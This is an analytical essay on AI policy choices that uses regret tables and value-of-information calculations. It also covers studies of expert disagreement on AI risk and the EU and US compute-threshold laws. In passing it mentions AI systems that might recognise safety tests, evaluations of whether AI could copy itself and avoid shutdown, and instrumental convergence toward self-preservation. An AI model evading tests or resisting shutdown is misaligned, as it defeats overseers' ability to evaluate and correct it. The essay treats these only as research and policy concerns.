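The dispute that the ban creates has higher stakes. Advisers who put the chance at 10% and 30% both support the testing rule until a ban becomes possible, and then the adviser at 30% should prefer the ban. The government gives up 40 units by choosing the ban if the true chance is 10%, and 60 by keeping the testing rule if it is 30%. An analyst who considered only the testing rule and no rule would have told the government to ignore this dispute.

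With all four options available, the preferred policy changes at risk levels of 0.5%, 8% and 18%. It no longer changes at 2%, the original flip point, because the milder rule is better at that level than either of the options that used to tie.

### Governments with different powers

Different disagreements can matter to governments that accept the same evidence, because their powers differ. An agency that can only accept or reject the testing rule needs to know whether the chance of the accident is above 2%. A legislature that can choose any option in the table needs to know whether it is above 18%, among other things.

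*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) uses a 1983 classification of policy instruments into four kinds: information, formal rules, economic incentives, and the government's own institutions and staff. A country with no leading AI developers may have little use for rules about how such developers train their systems. It could still warn its hospitals and banks about the risks, pay them to improve their defences, or train emergency staff. To choose among those measures, it would need to know what an accident would damage and how quickly. A disagreement about whether a developer's tests can find dangerous faults might be a decision crux for the country where the developer is based but not for this one.

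### Waiting for a warning

The government could also add a trigger policy to its options. Suppose it pays 1 unit to monitor AI systems for signs of danger and adopts the testing rule only if a warning appears. As in the earlier regret table, the chance of the accident is either 0.5% or 10%. Assume for now that the monitor is perfect, so it gives an immediate warning if the chance is 10% and no warning if it is 0.5%.

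If the chance is 0.5%, the government wastes the 1 unit it spent on monitoring. If the chance is 10%, the government adopts the rule and ends up 1 unit worse off than if it had done so without monitoring. The trigger policy's largest regret is therefore 1 unit, compared with 7.5 for adopting the rule now and 40 for not adopting it.

The dispute over the size of the risk matters much less when the trigger policy is available. An adviser certain of either estimate should still object to that policy, but only because monitoring costs 1 unit. Settling the dispute is therefore worth at most 1 unit, whatever weights the government gives the two estimates, compared with as much as 6.3 units without the monitor.

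A real monitor would sometimes miss the danger. Let *m* be the probability that it gives no warning when the chance of the accident is 10%. The government would then go without a rule worth 40 units, so its average regret in the high-risk case, which is also its largest, is

40*m* + 1

This is lower than the 7.5 units for adopting the rule now only if *m* is below about 16%. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret can therefore decide without settling which estimate of the risk is right. Its decision depends on whether the monitor would miss the danger more than about 16% of the time.

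A government willing to put weights on the two estimates would use a different cut-off. The last column of the table shows how much weight it could give the 10% estimate with the trigger policy still having the best average result.

| Probability of a missed warning | Largest regret | Weights on 10% for which the trigger policy is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.5% to 87% |
| 10% | 5 | 2.8% to 57% |
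| 30% | 13 | 3.6% to 33% |
| 50% | 21 | 5% to 24% |

With a perfect monitor, people who give the high estimate a weight of 5% should choose the same policy as people who give it 80%. As the monitor gets worse, the range of weights that support the same policy narrows, and their disagreement matters more.

False alarms do much less damage in this example, since adopting the rule when it isn't needed loses only 7.5 units. The government could reasonably choose a sensitive monitor and accept frequent false alarms.

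A late warning causes losses, as a missed one does. If the costs and savings are spread evenly over ten years, each year of delay in the high-risk case loses 4 units. An otherwise perfect monitor would have to give its warning within about 19 months for the trigger policy to have a lower maximum regret than adopting the rule now.

The government might also fail to keep its promise, as might the AI companies that have made trigger commitments. If the monitor misses 10% of dangers and the government ignores 10% of the warnings, the government fails to introduce the rule in 19% of high-risk cases, which is above the cut-off. Researchers could estimate how often the monitor misses dangers by testing it on systems with planted faults, although the results would be less reliable if the systems recognised the tests. It would be harder to predict whether a future government will act on a warning.

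### Starting a risk assessment from the options

If the available options determine which disagreements matter, it makes sense to list the options before studying the disagreements. Risk assessors have often done the reverse, estimating the danger before anyone lists possible responses. Committees of the US National Research Council criticised this order in two reports.

In *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the opening chapter of *Understanding Risk* (1996), a National Academies committee wrote that an informed decision requires "getting the right science" as well as getting the science right. One of its examples was dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a $6 million reassessment that drew on an estimated $1 billion of research, but scientists still disagreed about how strongly dioxin causes cancer. The committee questioned how much agreement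 would have helped, because officials were mostly deciding matters such as where to put waste incinerators and how to clean up polluted sites, which involved many other chemicals and other kinds of harm.

Expensive research can fail to inform a decision if it leaves out one of the options. The US government had spent billions of dollars studying whether nuclear waste would leak from proposed underground repositories, most recently at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But nobody had comprehensively compared burying the waste with keeping it at the surface for some decades, which regulators considered acceptably safe well into the next century. Without that comparison, a better estimate of leakage could not by itself settle whether the government needed a permanent repository yet.

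*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 National Academies report on how EPA assesses risks, turned the idea into a procedure. The agency would first ask what options exist for reducing a suspected hazard, usually including doing nothing. It would then plan an assessment that could distinguish between those options, carry it out, and check whether it had succeeded. If it hadn't, the agency would return to planning. The report warned that an assessment done without a decision in view often has no clear stopping point.

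The committee also wanted assessors to say which option each estimate favours. If one credible model implies a substantial risk and another implies none, assessors should report which option is better under each model and how likely each model is to be right. Averaging the models into a single "best estimate" would hide this information. In the invented example, an assessor who gives equal weight to 0.5% and 10% might report a 5.25% chance. A government that treated that figure as known would adopt the testing rule, for a net benefit of 16.25 units, and see no reason to pay for monitoring. If it knew that the chance was either 0.5% or 10%, and that each figure favoured a different policy, it could see the case for waiting for a warning. With a perfect monitor, the trigger policy has an average net benefit of 19 units.

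Adam Finkel, a member of the 2009 committee, calls his version of the approach solution-focused risk assessment. He would start by asking how good the available solutions are instead of how bad the problem is. Comparing solutions also means checking their side effects. In slides published by ASU College of Law (2014), Finkel examines a warning that restricting methylene chloride, a hazardous solvent, would push factories towards flammable substitutes such as acetone. He counts 46 US accidents involving acetone between 1990 and 2004, none of them in applications that used methylene chloride, and adds that the overall accident rate fell after the government regulated methylene chloride. Researchers could similarly check where developers went after earlier rules to test the claim that an AI rule would drive them abroad.

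### Who draws up the menu

Starting from the options could give experts too much influence over the choice. If assessors know which policies are under consideration, they may skew their estimates to support the one they prefer, and officials may press them to skew the results. An influential 1983 report recommended keeping risk assessment conceptually separate from policy decisions, partly to stop officials from interfering with the science. The 2009 National Academies committee replied that withholding the options from analysts does not prevent interference, because an official can still order them to make a risk look bigger or smaller. It proposed clear roles, published assumptions, written records and yearly independent reviews of selected decisions.

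Those safeguards may catch an altered estimate more easily than an omitted option. An expert who thinks a ban is unrealistic may leave it out of the analysis in good faith, and the analysis then no longer shows the dispute between the advisers at 10% and 30%. The committee acknowledged that someone could manipulate the process by restricting the options, and that groups with more power or information would find it easier to get theirs considered. It suggested that EPA answer every proposed option in writing, either by evaluating it or by explaining why another option is better in every respect. That would at least let outsiders see what the analysts had left out.

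Assessors may also overlook hazards for which no option exists. The value-of-information calculation gives zero value to learning about a danger that no available policy would reduce, even though the discovery might prompt someone to invent a policy. This matters for AI because researchers may find a dangerous capability before anyone has a remedy for it. The committee accepted that an agency will sometimes need to assess a hazard just to find out how large it is, and recommended continual attention to both problems and options.

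New options can also emerge during an assessment. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report, describes negotiations over drinking water. Chlorine kills microbes but reacts with organic matter to form chemicals that can cause cancer. EPA saw a trade-off between infections and cancer, to be settled by limiting the chemicals. Some negotiators wanted to remove the organic matter first, which would reduce both dangers. The negotiators never agreed on how to define the problem, but they agreed on what an acceptable solution would have to achieve, such as protecting health at an affordable cost. They eventually proposed both a limit on the chemicals and a rule to prevent pollution, a result nobody had anticipated.

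The National Academies' *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, a chapter of the 2009 report, recommended that EPA set up a team of senior staff to develop options, and the committee expected the list of options to change during an assessment. There is little evidence that these approaches improve decisions. The 1996 committee noted that many of its examples had never been carefully evaluated, and the 2009 committee asked EPA to try its procedure in demonstration projects first.

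### Policies that opposed forecasters both support

In April 2025, two widely read publications made very different predictions about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly once AI systems can automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, says a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

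*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint essay by authors from both sides, sets out a good deal of agreement on policy, although the two groups' forecasts remained far apart. The *AI 2027* group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

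| Issue | What both groups support | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that may not behave as intended | Treat every AI system as potentially unsafe, and develop controls that work even if it is | Whether such controls would hold for strong AGI |
| Critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | Do not let current AI systems control them autonomously | How far people might safely hand over important decisions in future |
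| Oversight of developers | Require openness about safety measures, regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers | How closely benchmark scores track what AI can do in real work |
| AI that automates AI research | Have governments watch for rapid progress in secret | Whether automation would lead to an explosive rise in capabilities |

Both groups also want governments to build their own technical expertise, and think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. For these policies, the date of strong AGI is a belief crux but not a decision crux, so a government can decide whether to protect whistleblowers, for example, without settling when strong AGI will arrive.

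Three of the five authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop in July 2025, and were surprised to find none. But five authors do not represent the whole field, and their agreement is not evidence that audits or whistleblower protection would prevent an accident. They might also disagree about how strict an audit should be or how much to spend on research.

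The options in the essay are also fairly mild. They do not include a pause in development, a limit on computing power or a ban on publishing model weights. Adding one of these would probably make the dispute over forecasts matter again, as the ban did for the advisers with estimates of 10% and 30%, because the case for making large sacrifices soon is stronger if strong AGI is a few years away.

The dispute over controls could also affect policy. Kapoor and Narayanan think that alignment (training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations) is helpful, but that other controls can help manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, rejects the view that control without alignment is enough. It also rejects the view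 that governments should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. If the controls would fail, a government has a reason to stop developers from building strong AGI until researchers have solved alignment. If they would work, it may be able to rely on restrictions on how people use the systems. Agreeing on a date for strong AGI would not resolve this dispute, because it is about whether the controls are effective.

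The two groups are also working together on measurements that could show which forecast is coming true before the outcome is obvious. Kapoor and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier admission that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The measurements could serve as the monitor in a trigger policy, but the essay does not specify what a government should do if they showed rapid progress. They would also miss progress that companies kept secret, so both groups have a reason to want disclosure requirements in place beforehand.

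## What studies of AI experts show about where they part

The joint essay on common ground had only five authors. Researchers have also studied larger groups of experts, but usually to learn what would change people's beliefs about AI and rarely to learn what would change the policies they support.

### A gap that eight weeks of discussion barely closed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. The institute found the concerned experts through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

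Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Lohn cites the starting figures. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments they heard during the project.

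Misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups also agreed about more than their forecasts of catastrophe suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

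The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but expected to respond to real demonstrations. If no such finding came, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for years without showing these capabilities.

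These forecasts date from 2023, so they show how the participants expected to react to such findings, not how they have reacted to anything evaluators have found since.

### Which news would change a forecast

The institute's researchers also tried a more systematic way to find informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which earlier events would substantially change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

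Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to score each question's "value of information", which in this study means how much the forecasters expected their belief to change. A question about an alarming event gets a low score if the forecaster thinks the event is almost impossible.

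McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions, drawn from interviews, with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The questions from the interviews were nine times as informative as the popular ones, but still not very informative. The best, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and a weak response to them, reached 6.3% of the highest possible score. The next best, at 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would, by 2030, do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the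 popular questions scored 0.28%. These were easy to beat on this measure because the platforms had not been trying to find questions that would change people's estimates of extinction risk.

The ratings came from only eight people, all relatively sceptical. The experts, who were highly concerned, tended to find questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did. McCaslin and colleagues cannot tell whether this difference reflects the two groups' views of the risk, their training or their skill at forecasting. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned participants similarly ranked questions about alignment highest, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Research that settles one group's main question may therefore do little to persuade the other group.

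### Disagreement about progress and about its effects

People may disagree about the future effects of AI because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do to the world. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

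The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They forecast economic growth in each scenario and gave an overall forecast that accounted for how likely they thought each one was.

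Karger and colleagues turned each economist's forecasts into a range of possible growth rates, with a probability for each rate. They pooled the ranges and worked out how much of the total variation came from each source. For average annual growth over the five years to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of progress | 16.1% |
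| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |

The economists' disagreement about AI progress adds little to their disagreement about economic growth, because they expected fairly similar growth in every scenario. Their median forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

The calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is likelier as disagreement about effects. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But raising that probability from 17% to 60% would lower expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point at the median forecasts, so this disagreement probably accounts for little of the 16.1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some economists may also have pictured more capable AI than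 others under the same scenario.

Their conclusion contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about AI and not about economics. Both could be right if they describe different groups of people. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may have missed people in the industry who expect the fastest progress. They also showed respondents historical data, which may have moved the forecasts closer to past growth rates.

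Experts also seem to disagree about causes when they discuss catastrophe. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated. They then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments to find where they conflicted. Koçak and colleagues call a conflict a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

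On existential risk, 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. Values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship.

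Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. But the guests are an unusual group, and they may not have said in an interview everything that led them to their views. The category of causes is also too broad to show how much the guests disagree about effectiveness, because it includes claims about how AI might become dangerous as well as claims about what would stop it.

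The study's comparison of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio bears more directly on a policy decision. They agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the labour market would adjust without deliberate policy, and whether harm to some people justifies urgent action to help them when the change is good on average. Evidence could help settle the first question, but the second is a dispute over values.

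### Forecasts and support for policies

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies for the United States. The table shows the economists' median estimates of how each would change annual growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have or want a job) in 2030, in percentage points. These estimates reflect each economist's overall view of how AI will progress.

| Policy | Growth | Participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
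|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, worth up to $25,000 a year | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for workers displaced by automation | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Federal spending on AI development of 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
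| A guaranteed job paying at least $15 an hour | 0 | +1 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The economists' estimates of the policies' effects do not explain which policies they supported. They thought the job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy, but they liked it least. Many expected it to create unproductive work. They thought better unemployment insurance would affect neither growth nor participation, but most favoured it, some because they saw it as a source of social stability.

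Differences in forecasts do not explain the gap between economists and the public either. The public was about four times as likely to support the job guarantee, but the two groups made similar forecasts, except that the public expected it to raise participation by two points and economists expected one. The two groups may value secure work differently, or disagree about effects that the survey did not ask them to estimate.

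Karger and colleagues argue that the best policies depend on how fast AI progresses and on its economic effects. Their survey cannot show whether respondents' support for policies depends on either, because they asked about support only once, without reference to any scenario. They compared the growth and employment forecasts of people who thought rapid progress more likely with those of people who thought it less likely, but they did not report a similar comparison of the policies each group supported.

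The economists also estimated what each policy would do if progress were rapid. Their median estimate of the job guarantee's effect on participation rose to two points, and their median estimate of AI spending's effect on growth fell to 0.2. No median effect changed direction. This is weak evidence that the speed of progress matters less to the choice among these six policies than it might seem. It is weak because some individual economists' estimates may have changed direction even though the medians did not.

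Field found a link between respondents' beliefs about AI and their views on whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Respondents tended to fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. They rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave. Those who thought the world should never build AGI averaged 1.8, while those who wanted to build it soon averaged 3.4.

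The link does not show that changing someone's mind about shutdown would change what they want, because people who want rapid progress may be more inclined to believe that they can switch AI off. "Never" and "soon" are also preferences about the technology, so a government would still have to choose a policy to achieve either one.

Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He suggests that communication about AI safety should start with basic concepts. That may help people who have never encountered the arguments, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their forecasts.

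### Why a large change in belief may not change a policy

The adversarial collaboration and the conditional-trees study both looked for belief cruxes, and a belief crux need not be a decision crux.

The hypothetical testing rule is worth adopting if the chance of an accident is above 2%. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 10% and is waiting for news that will move it to 5% or 15%. Another puts it at 2.5% and is waiting for news that will move it to 1.5% or 3.5%. For each expert, the two results are equally likely.

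| Estimate now | Estimate after the news | Better option after the news | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% or 15% | The rule in both cases | 0 |
| 2.5% | 1.5% or 3.5% | No rule at 1.5%, the rule at 3.5% | 1.25 units |

Only the second expert has any reason to wait for the news before choosing, even though the first expert's estimate moves more, both in percentage points (five compared with one) and relative to the original estimate (50% compared with 40%).

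For the same reason, narrowing the gap between two groups can be a misleading goal. Suppose the final forecasts in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, were estimates of the invented accident. News that lowered the concerned group's estimate to 10% would close half the gap, but the groups should still disagree about the rule. If news instead raised the sceptics' estimate to just over 2%, both groups should support the rule, even though less than a tenth of the gap would have closed.

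The 5% figure for one of the best questions does not show which kind of movement to expect. It is also an average over the possible answers, and a question's average could be low because the sceptics think a worrying answer is unlikely, even though that answer would move them past the flip point.

Shares of variation have a similar weakness. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for only 0.3% of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts, but it could still change a decision about whether to prepare for rapid progress. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If an emergency programme for displaced workers were worth its cost only when that probability exceeded 10%, the first group should oppose it and the second should support it.

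Studies of belief have the advantage that researchers can carry them out without knowing which policies a government is considering. Their results can also help many organisations decide what to monitor. McCaslin and colleagues asked each forecaster to estimate the probability of extinction under both answers to a question. An analyst could reuse these data to check whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the flip point for a real policy.

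The results would depend heavily on the policy. Extinction would be a far greater loss than 1,000 units, so the flip point for a precaution with few drawbacks could be below even the sceptics' 0.12%. In that case, both groups should already support the precaution if they agree that it would work. For a measure with major drawbacks, such as a long pause in development, the flip point could fall between the groups' estimates or above both.

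### What a study of decision cruxes would ask

A study of decision cruxes would have to start with a decision, such as whether an agency should adopt the testing rule, the milder rule or neither. It could then ask each expert:

1. Which of these options do you prefer now?
2. How likely is an accident under each option, and how much harm would it do?
3. What would each option cost, including its side effects?
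4. For each question in dispute, how likely is each possible answer, and could researchers find it before the agency has to choose?
5. If you learned that a particular answer was true, how would your estimates for each option change, and which option would you then prefer?

The last question identifies which disagreements would change the decision, and the others help an analyst estimate how valuable it would be to settle each disagreement. Asking about every option also shows where experts disagree about how well the options would work.

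Asking experts for their preferences as well as their estimates is useful because the two may conflict. An expert whose estimates favour the testing rule might still oppose it, like the economists who opposed a job guarantee although they expected it to raise participation. The analyst could then ask what the estimates leave out, which might be another effect of the policy or a value that no forecast would change.

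If such a study covered three options and ten disputed questions, each with two possible answers, every expert would have to give 60 estimates of risk alone. The economic survey already took respondents eight hours on average. Researchers could shorten the task by first collecting rough ranges for risk, cost and effectiveness, then asking detailed questions only about disputes that might change the choice. They should also test some of those disputes in pairs.

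They would also need to recruit different people. Both of the institute's studies used participants who were either highly concerned or relatively sceptical, which is a good way to study a wide disagreement. But experts whose estimates are near a flip point are more likely to change their recommendation in response to modest evidence, and a study of the two extremes may include very few of them.

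Karger and colleagues came closest to this design, because they asked about the effects of specific policies and support for them. In a future survey, they could ask respondents which policies they would support if AI progress were slow, and which if it were rapid. The answers would show whether settling the disagreement about the speed of progress would change which policies they support.

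## Compute thresholds: the disputes that decide whether and how to use them

An analyst can apply these tests to an existing policy, compute thresholds. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a model's developer takes on legal duties.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes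 guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The law also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed other parts of the AI Act but left the threshold at 10²⁵.

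Three US states use a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table gives the main duties, based on Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

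| State | Main duties |
|---|---|
| California | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and, for large developers, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Publish transparency reports, report incidents within 72 hours and, for large developers, publish a safety plan |
| Illinois | Publish transparency reports, report incidents within 72 hours (24 if they threaten imminent death or serious injury) and, for large developers, undergo a yearly independent audit |

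A government deciding what to do about thresholds has at least six options.

| Option | What triggers the duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | How people use a model, or the harm it causes | Liability law |
| Fixed threshold | A set amount of training compute | The 10²⁶ in the state laws |
| Updated threshold | An amount that regulators revise | The Commission's power to change the EU figure |
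| Capability test | What the model can do | The AI Act's classification of models by capability |
| Company size | Revenue or spending | The states' $500 million test for extra duties |
| Combination | Two or more of these | The AI Act and all three state laws |

### How well compute predicts danger

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the main case for thresholds in 2024. More training compute tends to make a model's predictions more accurate, more accurate models tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these links is exact, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They favour it because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and the companies that supply the computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Large training runs are also expensive,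 so a threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the cost of computing power at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

They would use a threshold only as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the regulator and study the model's risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society.

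The same year, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds written into law were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the laws and overlooked the limited purpose a threshold could serve. Both sides accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, so much of their disagreement is about what crossing a threshold should trigger.

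Suppose the government applies the invented testing rule to every model above a threshold, at a cost of 10 units per model. Some of these models are harmless, and each of the others has a 10% chance of causing the accident. Testing a dangerous model has a net benefit of 40 units and testing a harmless one wastes 10, so the threshold breaks even if one in five models above it is dangerous.

Now suppose that crossing the threshold triggers only a report, which costs 1 unit and reveals whether the model is dangerous. The government then applies the testing rule only to the dangerous models. This arrangement breaks even if one in 40 models is dangerous, or one in 20 if the reports miss half of the dangerous ones. An expert who thinks one in ten is dangerous should reject the first arrangement and support the second.

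How demanding the duties above a compute threshold should be therefore depends on how well compute predicts danger. Whether to have a threshold at all is less likely to depend on this, provided the first duties are light. If many dangerous models fall below the threshold, the government has a reason to add another trigger, but not to stop examining the models above it.

### How fast algorithms improve

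Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the compute a capability requires falls to a tenth in

log 10 / log *g* years

The table applies this to three illustrative rates. The last column shows the compute needed, after two and a half years, to match a model that originally took 10²⁵ operations.

| Improvement per year | Time for a capability to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Compute needed after 2.5 years instead of 10²⁵ |
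|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

A sixtyfold rate is hard to believe as a long-term average. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At the sixtyfold rate, a single A100 could train a model to match a leading one from two and a half years earlier in about two weeks. The rate is more plausible for a brief period or a narrow task.

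The rate affects how often a government should review its threshold. If regulators review a threshold every two years, it would be out of date by a factor of 9 by the next review at the threefold rate, and by a factor of 36 at the sixfold rate. The EU has been slow even by the standard of the threefold rate. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the EU's threshold in April 2026 still reflected the technology of two and a half years before, and the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

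Whether the rate of improvement also affects the decision to have a threshold depends on how quickly a government can respond to what it learns. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with ten times the threshold compute. Officials learn of the danger because the developer has to report on the model. They then have 2.1 years at the threefold rate, or seven months at the sixtyfold rate, before another developer can match the model using less compute than the threshold. If the government needs a year to lower the threshold or take some other precaution, the threshold gives enough warning only if the rate is no higher than tenfold per year. Experts who estimate the rate at three and six should then agree that the warning is sufficient, and one who estimates it at 60 should disagree.

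Even that expert might keep the threshold, because seven months' warning is better than none and a report takes little effort. The argument for dropping it is stronger if the duties are burdensome or if officials would neglect models below the threshold.

### Whether to move the line up or down

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, since they let developers match a model's capabilities with less compute. But developers also keep training larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold could eventually cover so many harmless models that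 regulators would have little time for the dangerous ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the government wants to cover every model with a particular capability, and efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations should fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the threshold should rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years, 144 times the other figure. Settling the dispute over efficiency would change the size of this gap, but the government would still have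 to decide which models to cover.

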